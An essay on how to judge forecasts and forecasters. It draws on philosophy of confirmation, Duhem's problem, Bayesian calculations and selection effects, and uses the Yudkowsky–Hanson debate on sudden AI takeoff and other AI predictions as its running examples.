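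Most of these accounts are versions of *weak predictivism*, which holds that a successful prediction matters as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory that isn't overfitted. *Strong predictivism* holds that prediction is in itself better than accommodating known data. The philosopher Roger White defends a strong version, arguing that even fully informed scientists can't be certain how reliable their own methods are, so they would still learn something from a successful prediction. He considers the weak version uncontroversial.

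Prediction can also be a bad sign. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that when a theorist builds a theory to fit existing data, it is less likely that anyone manipulated or fabricated the data to suit the theory than when the theory came first.

Syrjänen accepts that prediction can have an advantage, but only a modest one in a narrow range of cases, and he thinks that fitting more known data can often outweigh it. He also argues that when many competing researchers try many theories over a long time, some will make striking, correct predictions from false theories. He would judge a theory by its implications, no matter when anyone worked them out. He looks at whether they are true, how specific they are, how much they cover, and what he calls their "counterfactual depth", roughly how far they extend to circumstances other than the actual ones.

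Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, studied what people without philosophical training think. Their 101 participants read about a patient who sees two doctors at a hospital that gives everyone the same 20 tests. One doctor hears the symptoms, diagnoses a made-up disease called Ebrosis, and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 will come back positive. The other hears the symptoms and sees the test results before diagnosing a different made-up disease, Morinus.

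The participants gave the predicted diagnosis a slightly higher probability, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests. They also rated the doctor who made the prediction as more reliable, and that difference was significant in both tests. In their written explanations for the probabilities, 29 people favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the accommodation and 59 had no preference, mostly because both doctors had the same evidence. Some of the 13 suspected the doctor who made the prediction of looking for results that would confirm his theory, although he had no control over the medical tests.

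I think the 29 were closer to the truth, though the 59 had a logical argument. The participants could not look up either disease, so they didn't know whether the three positive tests were typical of it. There are 1,140 ways to choose three tests from 20, so a doctor who knew only that three would be positive would rarely name the right ones. The correct prediction is therefore good evidence that the doctor who made it understood the disease. The other doctor may have known just as much, but he had no opportunity to show it.

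### Who won the debate on sudden takeoff?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project was likely to improve itself so fast that within weeks or hours it would be far more capable than anything else, which he called "foom". Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people building on each other's inventions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

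Yudkowsky later claimed that he "came off better" than Hanson, given how history went. In May 2022 a blogger called Jotto999 objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who constantly warns of a recession, refuses to say when it will come, and takes credit whenever share prices fall. He wanted forecasters to write their forecasts down beforehand, word them clearly enough that people would agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out flukes and cherry-picking. He dismissed claims about who won an old debate as "post-hoc opinions".

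Yudkowsky's reply gave his critics another example. That April, after the forecasting site Metaculus moved its forecast date for an early form of general AI about five years closer, he had mocked the site by asking what it would predict its own forecast to be in three years. A month later the date moved closer again, and Yudkowsky claimed his question as "a successful advance prediction". Commenter Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Someone else added that a five-year move at some point in three years was likely anyway. The date later moved seven years further away in two months, and then more than five years closer.

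Zack Davis, who also commented on Jotto999's post, thought some statements in the debate could be scored. For example, Hanson had been impressed by Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world by hand. He predicted that AI able to use Cyc would be feasible "well before" AI able to use ordinary human writing. That prediction seems to have been wrong, since large language models learn from ordinary writing. But Davis agreed that asking whose worldview was "less surprised" by events is too subjective to count as a track record. He thought finding reasons why events were less surprising under your views is not much harder than finding reasons for the views themselves.

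In accommodation, someone who already knows what happened has to decide what each worldview would have led people to expect, and can adjust that decision like a free parameter to fit the outcome. Hanson's statement about Cyc leaves little room for this because he named two achievements and predicted which would come first, so a reader in 2008 could have said exactly what would refute it.

Christiano, also commenting on Jotto999's post, gave credit to both sides. He thought Yudkowsky had been much better than Hanson on how fast AI would advance and on whether general methods would beat ones engineered for each field. Hanson had suggested that human-level AI might take 300 years, based partly on asking researchers how far their fields had come. Melanie Mitchell had told Hanson that her field, analogical reasoning, had gone 5 per cent of the way in 20 years. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten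 puzzles of the kind she used, and it got nine right.

However, Yudkowsky had thought that a team of about nine people might build an AI that took over the world. By 2022, AI projects cost billions of dollars, and their results depended more on scale and engineering than on clever ideas. Yudkowsky had also expected AI to pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance, a prediction Christiano thought was "faring poorly across domains". Overall, Christiano preferred Yudkowsky's 2008 views to Hanson's, but did not think Yudkowsky had clearly won.

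A year later another blogger reviewed some 700 pages of the debate and reached a different verdict. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson slightly ahead. The post gave Yudkowsky two clear points, for dismissing Cyc and for expecting AI before computer emulations of human brains. It gave Hanson three, for expecting that AI systems would easily share what they learned, that improvements in one project would help others, and that computing power would matter a great deal. Two other disputes were too unclear to call.

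Some readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* would have given the point about sharing learned knowledge to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new models from scratch. That would change the simple count from 3–2 for Hanson to 3–2 for Yudkowsky.

People can also misremember what they argued. Yudkowsky said that in the debate he had argued for simple AI designs that work across many fields, and had pointed out that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". The blogger searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, but nobody can credit him with it based on the debate.

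### What 2025 and 2026 settled

Some of these points are no longer in serious dispute. Hanson's 300-year estimate and the idea that brain emulations might come first both look hopeless now that AI has scored 94 per cent on FrontierMath. The same general-purpose models now write software, pass economics exams and solve Olympiad problems, which favours Yudkowsky's view on general methods. Hanson was right that large organisations selling products to the world would build advanced AI, although the leading companies also have stronger models they haven't released.

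The evidence on computing power is more mixed than it looked in 2022. Better algorithms have since contributed a large share of progress, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But in 2008 he also estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996, while today's best models need vastly more computing power.

Christiano's point about mediocre performance has also become less clear. AI took many years to become mediocre at most intellectual work, but it went from a D to an A on Caplan's exam in about two months.

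None of this settles whether a sudden takeoff will happen. AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, which is how Yudkowsky thought a takeoff would start. So far, though, several companies have stayed close to one another, and their progress has taken months and years. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario described in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, AI takes over all AI research in 2027 and an "intelligence explosion" follows. Because that forecast has a date, it will be easier to score than the 2008 debate.

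Even if explosive growth arrived on schedule, it would not completely vindicate Yudkowsky. Christiano says a $10 trillion company that grows explosively to $300 trillion is "not the same game" as nine people taking over the world, so anyone scoring the debate would have to decide how much of Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction was about speed and how much was about the size of the group involved.

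## Which part of a worldview does a correct forecast support?

Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction combined a claim about speed with a claim about the size of the group, and either could turn out to be true without the other. Most worldviews combine many more claims. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster may believe that more computing power will keep making AI more capable, that people will lose control of the resulting systems, that companies will build them anyway, and that governments will react too late. When AI improves as this person forecast, whether that makes the disaster more likely depends on how the claims are related.

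### From the part to the whole and back

In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* (1945), the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for everything that follows from it, because a consequence is only part of what the hypothesis asserts. He called this the *special consequence condition*.

He rejected the opposite rule, that evidence for a claim is also evidence for any stronger claim that contains it, because the two rules together would make anything evidence for anything. For example, seeing a raven is evidence for "this is a raven". By the opposite rule, it is also evidence for "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" (Hooke's law describes how far springs stretch). By the special consequence condition, seeing the raven is then evidence for Hooke's law.

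People who argue from a forecast to a worldview often reason that because AI's progress supports the claim about computing power, it also supports the worldview that contains this claim, and therefore what that worldview implies about losing control.

Hempel blocked the argument by rejecting the step from the part to the whole. Rudolf Carnap objected to the step from the whole to the part, which Hempel accepted. Wesley Salmon explains in *Confirmation and Relevance* that Carnap noticed two meanings of "confirm". It can mean that a claim is highly probable given all the evidence, or that new evidence has made the claim more probable than it was. Hempel's rule holds for high probability, since whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim. It fails for increases in probability, which are what people mean when they cite a successful forecast.

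The philosopher Ken Gemes gives an example with two dice. The claim "die A is even and die B is odd" has a probability of 25 per cent. If we learn that die A shows a 2, the probability rises to 50 per cent. "Die B is odd" follows from the claim, but its probability doesn't change, because we have learned nothing about die B.

Carnap found stranger cases. In one, which Salmon retells, ten people play in a chess tournament, each equally likely to win.

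| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

If we learn that a woman won, the probability that the winner came from out of town rises from 50 to 60 per cent. But the probability that the winner was either from out of town or a senior falls from 70 to 60 per cent, even though everyone from out of town fits that broader description. If we learn instead that a man won, the probability that the winner was local and the probability that the winner was a junior each rise from 50 to 60 per cent, while the probability that the winner was a local junior falls from 30 to 20 per cent. So evidence can raise the probability of each claim in a worldview and still lower the probability that they are all true.

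### Computing power and loss of control

Let A be the claim that more computing power will keep making AI more capable, and B the claim that loss of control is the likely result. Suppose we give each a probability of 50 per cent and treat them as independent. We then observe an event that is four times as likely if A is true as if A is false, and that bears on B only through A.

| Worldview | Before | After |
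|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% | 40% |
| A but not B | 25% | 40% |
| B but not A | 25% | 10% |
| Neither | 25% | 10% |

If the probability of A rises from 50 to 80 per cent while B stays at 50 per cent, the probability of a worldview that combines A and B rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The probability of an optimist's worldview that accepts A and denies B rises by the same amount, because the whole gain comes from A.

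The same thing would happen if B were a claim about Atlantis. Philosophers call this the *problem of irrelevant conjunctions*. Evidence that supports a hypothesis also seems to support that hypothesis combined with any other claim. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, accept that it does, but show that on two common measures it supports the combination less than the hypothesis alone. One measure is the rise in probability, which is 30 points for A and 15 for the pair. In general, the pair's rise is A's rise multiplied by the probability of B if A is true. The other measure is the Bayes factor of a claim against its denial, which is 4 for A and 2 for the pair.

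Another measure divides the probability afterwards by the probability before. It gives A and the pair the same score, since 80/50 and 40/25 are both 1.6. *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* objects that solutions of this kind depend on the choice of measure and only reduce the conflict with intuition. In arguments about worldviews, we can usually avoid this dispute by asking how B's probability changed.

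B's probability does change if B depends on A. Suppose we think loss of control (B) is 60 per cent likely if more computing power keeps yielding ability (A), because the systems will become very powerful, and 30 per cent likely if it doesn't. With A at 50 per cent, B starts at 45 per cent. After the event A is at 80 per cent, so B rises to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30, or 54 per cent. B's rise of 9 points is A's rise of 30 points multiplied by 0.3, the gap between the 60 and 30 per cent estimates.

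Someone else may expect more able systems to help people stay in control, and so reverse the two numbers. That person also starts with B at 45 per cent, but the same event lowers it to 36. The two people agree on how strongly the event supports A but disagree on whether A makes B more or less likely, and the event provides no evidence about that. A pessimist who cites AI's progress as vindication therefore still has to argue that greater ability leads to loss of control, and the pessimistic worldview depends mostly on that argument.

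Sceptics run into the same problem when they combine "AI output is unreliable" with "AI systems cannot reason". Suppose a lawyer finds that a chatbot has invented several court cases. This is strong evidence that its output is unreliable. A system that can't reason would have, say, a 95 per cent chance of making such mistakes at some point, but a system that can reason and sometimes fills gaps with guesses might have an 80 per cent chance. The first probability is 1.19 times the second, so the invented cases would raise an undecided person's confidence that AI systems cannot reason from 50 to 54 per cent.

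The Olympiad result separates the two claims better. Both gold-medal models missed a problem, so neither was fully reliable, but it is hard to explain how they solved the other five if they could not reason. A sceptic who defined reasoning so strictly that any blunder showed its absence would have to conclude that few people can reason.

### What a forecast needs besides a theory

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a forecast almost never comes from a single claim, although the examples so far treat it as if it did. To get a forecast out of a theory, people also need *auxiliary assumptions* about things such as the instruments, the surrounding conditions and other theories. Hempel noted that even Einstein's forecast about starlight required mechanics and optics as well as relativity.

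In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem discusses Isaac Newton's idea that light is a stream of tiny projectiles. This idea, together with Newton's assumptions about how water and air attract the projectiles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water, and many physicists concluded that light could not consist of projectiles. Duhem argued that the experiment showed only that the system as a whole contained at least one error, which might have been in the assumptions about attraction. He believed physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's measurements if they had thought it worth the trouble.

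Pierre Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is at fault from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel.

To forecast a benchmark score, people need a view of how AI improves, but also assumptions about how much computing power companies will buy, how hard the remaining questions are, and whether the answers have leaked into the training data. Todd's forecast of 32 per cent on FrontierMath was far too low, so something he relied on was wrong, but we can't tell what from the score alone.

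### How blame and credit spread

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' theorem to work out which assumptions a failed prediction should count against. His example was the Moon, which seemed to be speeding up very slightly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate how large this effect should be, and astronomers saw it as a triumph when his answer agreed with observation. In the nineteenth century John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected answer no longer agreed, but astronomers treated this as only a minor embarrassment.

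The calculation relied on the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too weak to matter. Dorling estimated that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 90 per cent and the assumption 60 per cent, and treated the two as independent. If both were true, the observed value was impossible. If the assumption was false, some unknown influence was at work, and the chance that it would produce the observed value was about 1 in 20 whether or not Newton was right. If the assumption was true and Newton was wrong, the chance was 1 in 1,000, because only about 1 in 50 rival theories implied an effect of this kind.

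| Newton's theory | Auxiliary assumption | Before | Chance of the observed value | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 54% | 0 | 0% |
| True | False | 36% | 1 in 20 | 89.7% |
| False | True | 6% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| False | False | 4% | 1 in 20 | 10.0% |

We get the last column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the observed value and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. The probability of Newton's theory falls from 90 to 89.7 per cent, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 60 to 0.3 per cent.

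Dorling repeated the calculation as if Laplace had been right, so that Newton's theory and the auxiliary assumption together implied the observed value. *The Duhem Problem* (2018) reports that the probability of Newton's theory then rises to 99.6 per cent and that of the auxiliary assumption to 96.4 per cent. This success multiplies the odds on Newton's theory by about 30, while the failure Adams found multiplies them by 0.97. Given these numbers, the astronomers were reasonable to celebrate Laplace's result and not worry much about Adams's.

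Laplace's case differs from the example of computing power and loss of control. He needed both Newton's theory and the assumption about friction to get his answer, so his success supported both. It would not have supported a claim that he held but didn't use in the calculation, unless that claim depended on one he did use.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, showed that the blame for a failure doesn't always go to the claim we trusted less. If we start with Newton's theory at 60 per cent and the auxiliary assumption at 90, the theory falls only to 56 per cent while the assumption drops to 6.7. Newton's theory holds up because nearly all its rivals also failed to account for the Moon's motion. If every rival had implied an effect of the right kind, a starting probability of 90 per cent for Newton's theory would have fallen to 78.

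Dorling contrasted this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories gave good reason to expect living standards to improve, so even if Marx's followers blamed an auxiliary assumption, the failure still counted heavily against his theory. Disputes about AI usually resemble Marx's case more than Newton's. When one camp's forecast fails, the other camp has often predicted the failure, so blaming the timing or a badly chosen benchmark only partly protects the theory.

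Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that this kind of calculation describes how someone assigned the blame but doesn't show that they assigned it correctly. If we swap the starting numbers and the other estimates between the theory and the auxiliary assumption, the blame falls on Newton's theory instead. She also thinks 0.3 per cent implies far too much certainty. The Moon's motion showed only that astronomers could not rule out an error in the assumption about friction. To conclude that friction was responsible, they needed a separate test of friction.

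Mayo's demand is more useful for judging excuses. Caplan met it by giving GPT-4 a new exam instead of arguing about how likely it was that the old exam's answers had leaked.

### When a missed forecast helps the theory

A theory can gain support even from a forecast that fails. Hal Caswell pointed this out to Dorling after finding a case in evolutionary biology, and Dorling worked out when it happens. In one of his examples, physicists tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. They found the effect that the idea implied, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of 2. Nobody could explain the gap by a mistake in the simple calculation or an outside influence. The physicists still took the result as strong support, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect an effect like this one. Relativistic quantum mechanics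 later explained the missing factor.

Todd's miss is similar. His number was wrong by 62 points, which counts against whatever method he used. But his broader belief that AI had room to improve gained more support from a score of 94 per cent than it would have from the 32 he forecast.

### The hard core and the protective belt

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built an account of science around Duhem's problem. He thought scientists work in *research programmes*, each with a *hard core* of central claims that its supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they instead change the *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions around the core. Lakatos considered this reasonable as long as the programme keeps making successful new predictions. He called such a programme "progressive", and one whose supporters only explain away failures "degenerating".

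Dorling's calculation shows why this leniency can be reasonable. A success multiplied the odds on Newton's theory by 30 and a failure by 0.97, so it would take about 115 such failures, each with a new auxiliary assumption to blame, to cancel one success. But he wrote his 1979 paper to attack the casual attitude to failure he saw in Lakatos and others. He thought that attitude was justified only when the theory starts well above 50 per cent and no plausible rival readily explains the awkward result. Disputes about AI rarely meet either condition.

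Even when scientists think the conditions hold, they can protect a false core. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of 36, and Prout's supporters blamed the measurements. Howson and Peter Urbach applied Dorling's method and found that confidence in Prout's hypothesis should have fallen only from 90 per cent to 87.8, while confidence in the measurements should have fallen from 60 to 7.3. Yet chlorine's atomic weight isn't a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The calculation was correct, but it started from 90 per cent confidence in the hypothesis, and chemists outside Britain had never been that confident.

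In AI debates, a believer's core might be the claim that more computing power and data bring more general ability, and a sceptic's that present methods have deep limits. Dates, benchmark scores and lists of tasks that AI will or won't manage mostly belong to the protective belt. If AI masters a task that a sceptic said it wouldn't, the sceptic can name another and keep the core. A believer who expected ability to come from larger training runs can add training by reward and more computation at the time of answering, as Todd's version of the scaling hypothesis does. Either change may be an improvement, but Lakatos would ask whether the new version predicts something the old one didn't.

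### Right for the wrong reason

A forecaster is *right for the wrong reason* when the event they forecast happens in a way their theory did not describe. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), later took credit for foreseeing AIDS. He had predicted that disease would increase because of overcrowding, or because hunger would weaken people's immune systems. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* cites the journalist Dan Gardner, who called it "a stretch" to count this as a forecast of AIDS. HIV spreads mainly through sex and blood, and well-fed people catch it too.

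Luu also points out that someone could get every forecast right even if all their stated reasons were wrong, through luck or an intuition they can't put into words. Like the fisherman who credited a sea spirit, they may deserve trust for their forecasts but not their explanations.

Some successful forecasts don't come from a theory. Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets from the Sun, correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt. But as Douglas and Magnus observe, nobody could explain why planets should follow the formula, so its successes didn't support any theory. When astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846, far from where the formula put it, they easily dismissed the earlier successes as flukes.

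Evidence about the route can strengthen a forecaster's case or reverse it. Suppose a sceptic holds that no company can make its AI models reliable enough to sell at a profit, and forecasts that a certain company will fail within three years. We might estimate the probabilities like this:

| Why the company fails | If the sceptic is right | If the sceptic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave because of errors | 30% | 5% |
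| It can't repay its debts | 10% | 15% |
| Either reason | 40% | 20% |

Failure through debt is a little less likely if the sceptic is right, because the company may lose its customers before its debts fall due. If we learn only that the company failed, the factor is 40 divided by 20, or 2, and an undecided person moves from 50 to 67 per cent in the sceptic's favour. If we also learn that customers left because of errors, the factor becomes 30 divided by 5, or 6, and that person moves to 86 per cent. If we instead learn that the cause was debt, the factor is 10 divided by 15, and the person ends at 40 per cent, less confident in the sceptic's theory than at the start even though the forecast came true.

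The total factor is the factor for the event multiplied by the factor for the route, given that the event happened. Here the route contributes a factor of 3 if customers left and one third if debt was the cause. So the causes of the November 2026 fall in share prices matter more to Marcus's technical argument than the size of the fall. Believers in scaling face the same question about benchmark scores, which may have risen because of better algorithms rather than scale.

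Sometimes a forecast comes true so perfectly that the result counts against the theory behind it. Dorling imagines a careful experiment on extrasensory perception in which the subject names a thousand hidden cards without a mistake. Defenders of extrasensory perception describe it as a delicate ability that depends on conditions, so even they should not expect a perfect score. Cheating explains such a score much better. Similarly, if an AI model gave the official answer to every exam question, including a few where that answer was a misprint, we should suspect that it had access to the answer key.

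## Can a correct forecast be a sign of poor judgement?

Someone who names a thousand hidden cards correctly has probably cheated. Even when a forecaster is honest, their most famous success can be a reason to trust them less. Rare events surprise most sensible people, so many of those who forecast one correctly are people who forecast rare events all the time and are usually wrong.

### The pundit who called the recession

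Imagine 1,000 economic forecasters. Fifty are skilled, and each correctly forecasts half of all recessions a year ahead. Another 50 are alarmists, who forecast a recession every year. The remaining 900 are guessers, who forecast a recession in 10 per cent of years, chosen at random.

When a recession arrives, 25 of the skilled forecasters, all 50 alarmists and 90 of the guessers will have predicted it. About 55 per cent of these 165 people are guessers who were lucky and 30 per cent are alarmists. The correct prediction has tripled the probability that a forecaster is skilled, but only to about 15 per cent.

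A second correct recession forecast barely helps us identify the skilled forecasters, because it rules out most of the guessers but none of the alarmists. To rule out the alarmists, we have to look at years without a recession. Suppose the skilled forecasters raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of such years, and we check five of these years.

| Forecasters who | Skilled | Alarmists | Guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
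| belong to the original 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| called one recession | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| called two recessions | 17% | 70% | 13% |
| called one and raised no false alarm in five calm years | 27% | 0% | 73% |
| called two and raised no false alarm in five calm years | 65% | 0% | 35% |

The proportions are invented, and a field with more skilled people would give better odds. But in any such field, a pundit's forecasts for calm years are about as informative as those for recessions, and hardly anyone remembers what the pundit said about the calm years.

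### Meeting only the winners

A reporter whose account appeared on the public radio station WBAA (2012) recalled that after the 2008 financial crisis hit, it became popular to search for gloomy predictions that had come true. Shortly before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the reporter had interviewed Richard Wolff, a Marxist economist, who said that the end of the housing bubble would lead to a much deeper crisis than anyone understood. The reporter didn't bother to check this with other economists, because Wolff was a Marxist.

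Liberal economists such as Paul Krugman and Dean Baker had also made gloomy forecasts. If a Marxist and a liberal both foresaw the crisis, their forecasts can't be strong evidence for one worldview over the other.

Once an outcome is known, a search for someone who predicted it will nearly always succeed. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. So when a programme introduces a guest who predicted the crash, the existence of such a guest is little evidence that some economists can foresee crashes, because it would be about as likely if none could (a Bayes factor close to 1).

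An old mail fraud exploits people's trust in correct forecasts. The fraudster writes to 6,400 people, telling half that a certain share will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the 3,200 who received the correct forecast, again telling half that the share will rise and half that it will fall. He repeats this each week, and after six weeks 100 people have received six correct forecasts. He then offers to sell them a seventh.

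A guesser would get six forecasts right only once in 64 attempts, so the recipients are impressed. For any one recipient, the run is 64 times as likely if the writer can foresee prices as if he is running the fraud, since only one in 64 of the fraud's targets sees six correct forecasts. The reason not to pay is the prior probability, because frauds are far more common than strangers who know next week's prices and sell them by post. Someone who reads a newspaper interview with one of the 100 has even weaker evidence. The fraud was certain to produce people with that story, so the reader should expect to find such a person about equally often whether or not the writer can foresee prices.

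A fraudster can seem to have foresight by making many different forecasts and showing people only the ones that came true. The public can be misled in the same way without anyone being dishonest. A thousand sincere commentators with different opinions make different forecasts, and the news then features the commentators who were right.

Warning people about the selection may not help much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants five "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion. Some participants saw only founders who had graduated from college, and others saw only founders who had dropped out. Both groups saw the same five companies, each of which had at least one founder of each kind. Participants read that there were plenty of examples on the other side, and had to acknowledge it. They then bet, for a $1 bonus,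 on whether a graduate or a dropout was more likely to found a unicorn.

People who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than those who had seen graduates. Most reported medium or high confidence, and many wrote about why their choice made sense. People who hear only about the successes of one kind of forecaster may find it just as easy to explain why that kind is wise.

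### Overreacting to weak evidence

Management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct forecast can lower the probability that the forecaster is skilled. In their formal model, extreme outcomes are very rare, so forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang as saying that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions.

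Suppose films' success scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and a film scoring 70 or more is a blockbuster. Before a film's release, each forecaster sees the result of a test screening, which equals the film's true score plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10.

Because the error varies as much as the films do, on average half of a test result's distance from 50 is noise. The best forecast is therefore halfway between 50 and the test result. A careful forecaster who sees a test result of 80 forecasts 65, while an overreactor ignores the noise and forecasts 80.

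Suppose a film scores 75. The overreactor forecast a blockbuster if their test result was at least 70, which happens 69 per cent of the time for a film this good. The careful forecaster did so only if their result was at least 90, which happens 7 per cent of the time. If the two types are equally common and we learn that someone correctly forecast this blockbuster, the probability that they are careful falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

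Yet the careful forecaster is better overall. Their typical error across all films (the square root of the average squared error) is 7.1 points, compared with 10 for the overreactor. The overreactor predicts a blockbuster for one film in 13, although only one film in 44 becomes a blockbuster. Fewer than one in five of the overreactor's blockbuster predictions are correct. The careful forecaster predicts a blockbuster for about one film in 430 and is right about three times in five.

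Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments and found results consistent with their model. In an interview about this work, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) attributed the wild predictions in the laboratory largely to personality. Warwick Business School, where he taught, reported that the people who made them were more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. According to the interview's summary of the findings, people who make wild but successful bets are remembered for those successes, although on average they are the worst predictors.

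### The economists in the Wall Street Journal

To see whether the same thing happens among professionals, Denrell and Fang used a regular Wall Street Journal survey of some 50 economists, who forecast inflation, interest rates and other figures. Keohane (2011) reports in *That guy who called the big one?* that they took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 per cent above or below the economists' average forecast.

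One economist correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else in the group, but had the worst overall record. This economist's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others. Across the group, economists who did better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse overall records.

One of them, Sung Won Sohn, ran a bank in California. After visiting a maker of $250 jeans that couldn't keep up with demand, he decided that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation in 2005. Most of the other forecasters expected inflation to fall. Sohn was right and finished first in the survey, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

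A writer on the investment blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data were too few. The writer asked why Denrell and Fang had not used more recent years and suspected that they might have selected the period. The writer had worked on forecasting studies but had never seen their measure of success. By the writer's account, the measure had a fairly strong correlation of 0.53 with a forecaster's average error.

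The objection is serious. Three years include only six or seven rounds of a half-yearly survey, and all the economists faced the same few surprises, so the data contain far fewer independent observations than forecasts. In a different three years, forecasters with a different temperament might have done badly. The 41.5 per cent figure also describes only one person, so the survey shows that the pattern can occur among professionals, but not how common it is.

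The model's mathematics doesn't depend on the survey, but Denrell sometimes claims more than either supports. He said in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", and that even two in a row are more likely to be a fluke. This is true only in some fields.

### When a success does show skill

In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) show that how a success should change our view of someone's ability depends on its Bayes factor, which is the probability that a capable person would succeed divided by the probability that an incapable person would. A correct forecast counts against the forecaster only when this factor is below 1, meaning that poor judges were more likely than good ones to make the forecast.

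The film example gives a factor of about 0.1 because the two forecasters have equally poor information and differ only in how strongly they react to it. To see the effect of better information, we can add an expert whose test screenings have an error of only 3 points. The expert also allows for noise, but there is little of it.

| Forecaster | Error in the test | Chance of calling the 75-point blockbuster | Typical error over all films |
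|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 7% | 7.1 |
| Overreactor | 10 | 69% | 10 |
| Expert | 3 | 86% | 2.9 |

If everyone is either careful or an expert, a correct call favours the expert by a factor of about 13. If everyone is either an expert or an overreactor, the factor is only 1.2, so we learn almost nothing. Denrell and Fang's result therefore holds when an event is rare, information about it is weak, forecasters differ mainly in how strongly they react to that information, and we hear about the success without the other forecasts. It fails when some forecasters know much more than others, or when the event is ordinary enough for careful people to forecast it.

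Denrell made an exception for Nate Silver, who correctly forecast all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. Silver's forecasts were close to what many others expected but more precise, and Denrell considered him a good predictor.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts only after extreme events can go badly wrong. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and scored three forecasters. The first knew everything knowable in advance, the second always forecast the average, and the third, the "extremist", added a large constant to the best possible forecast.

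| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5 per cent of outcomes. Lerch and colleagues show that this distortion disappears if we group cases by what people forecast instead of by what happened. We should ask how often a crash followed when a person forecast one, not how many of the actual crashes that person forecast.

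The same distortion can affect debates about AI. During Todd's 18 months of AI progress, results far exceeded what nearly everyone had expected. In such a period, people who always expect the fastest progress, whether or not they have real knowledge, will forecast better than people who weigh the evidence carefully. Likewise, people who always expect a crash will do best when share prices fall. To find out who has real knowledge, we need to check each group's forecasts from periods when its usual prediction was wrong.

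### The recessions that economists miss

People who predict recessions become famous largely because most economists don't predict them. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which a country's output fell as a recession and found 153, about 12 per cent of the years they examined. In April of the year before each recession, the average private-sector forecast predicted a fall in output for only 5 of the 153. By October of the recession year, it still missed 35.

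The economists also raised few false alarms. In the 1,153 years without a recession, they wrongly forecast one the previous April only eight times. A recession therefore followed 5 of their 13 early recession forecasts. That is 38 per cent, compared with the usual 12 per cent, and the Bayes factor is 4.7. These early forecasts were good evidence of a coming recession, but very rare.

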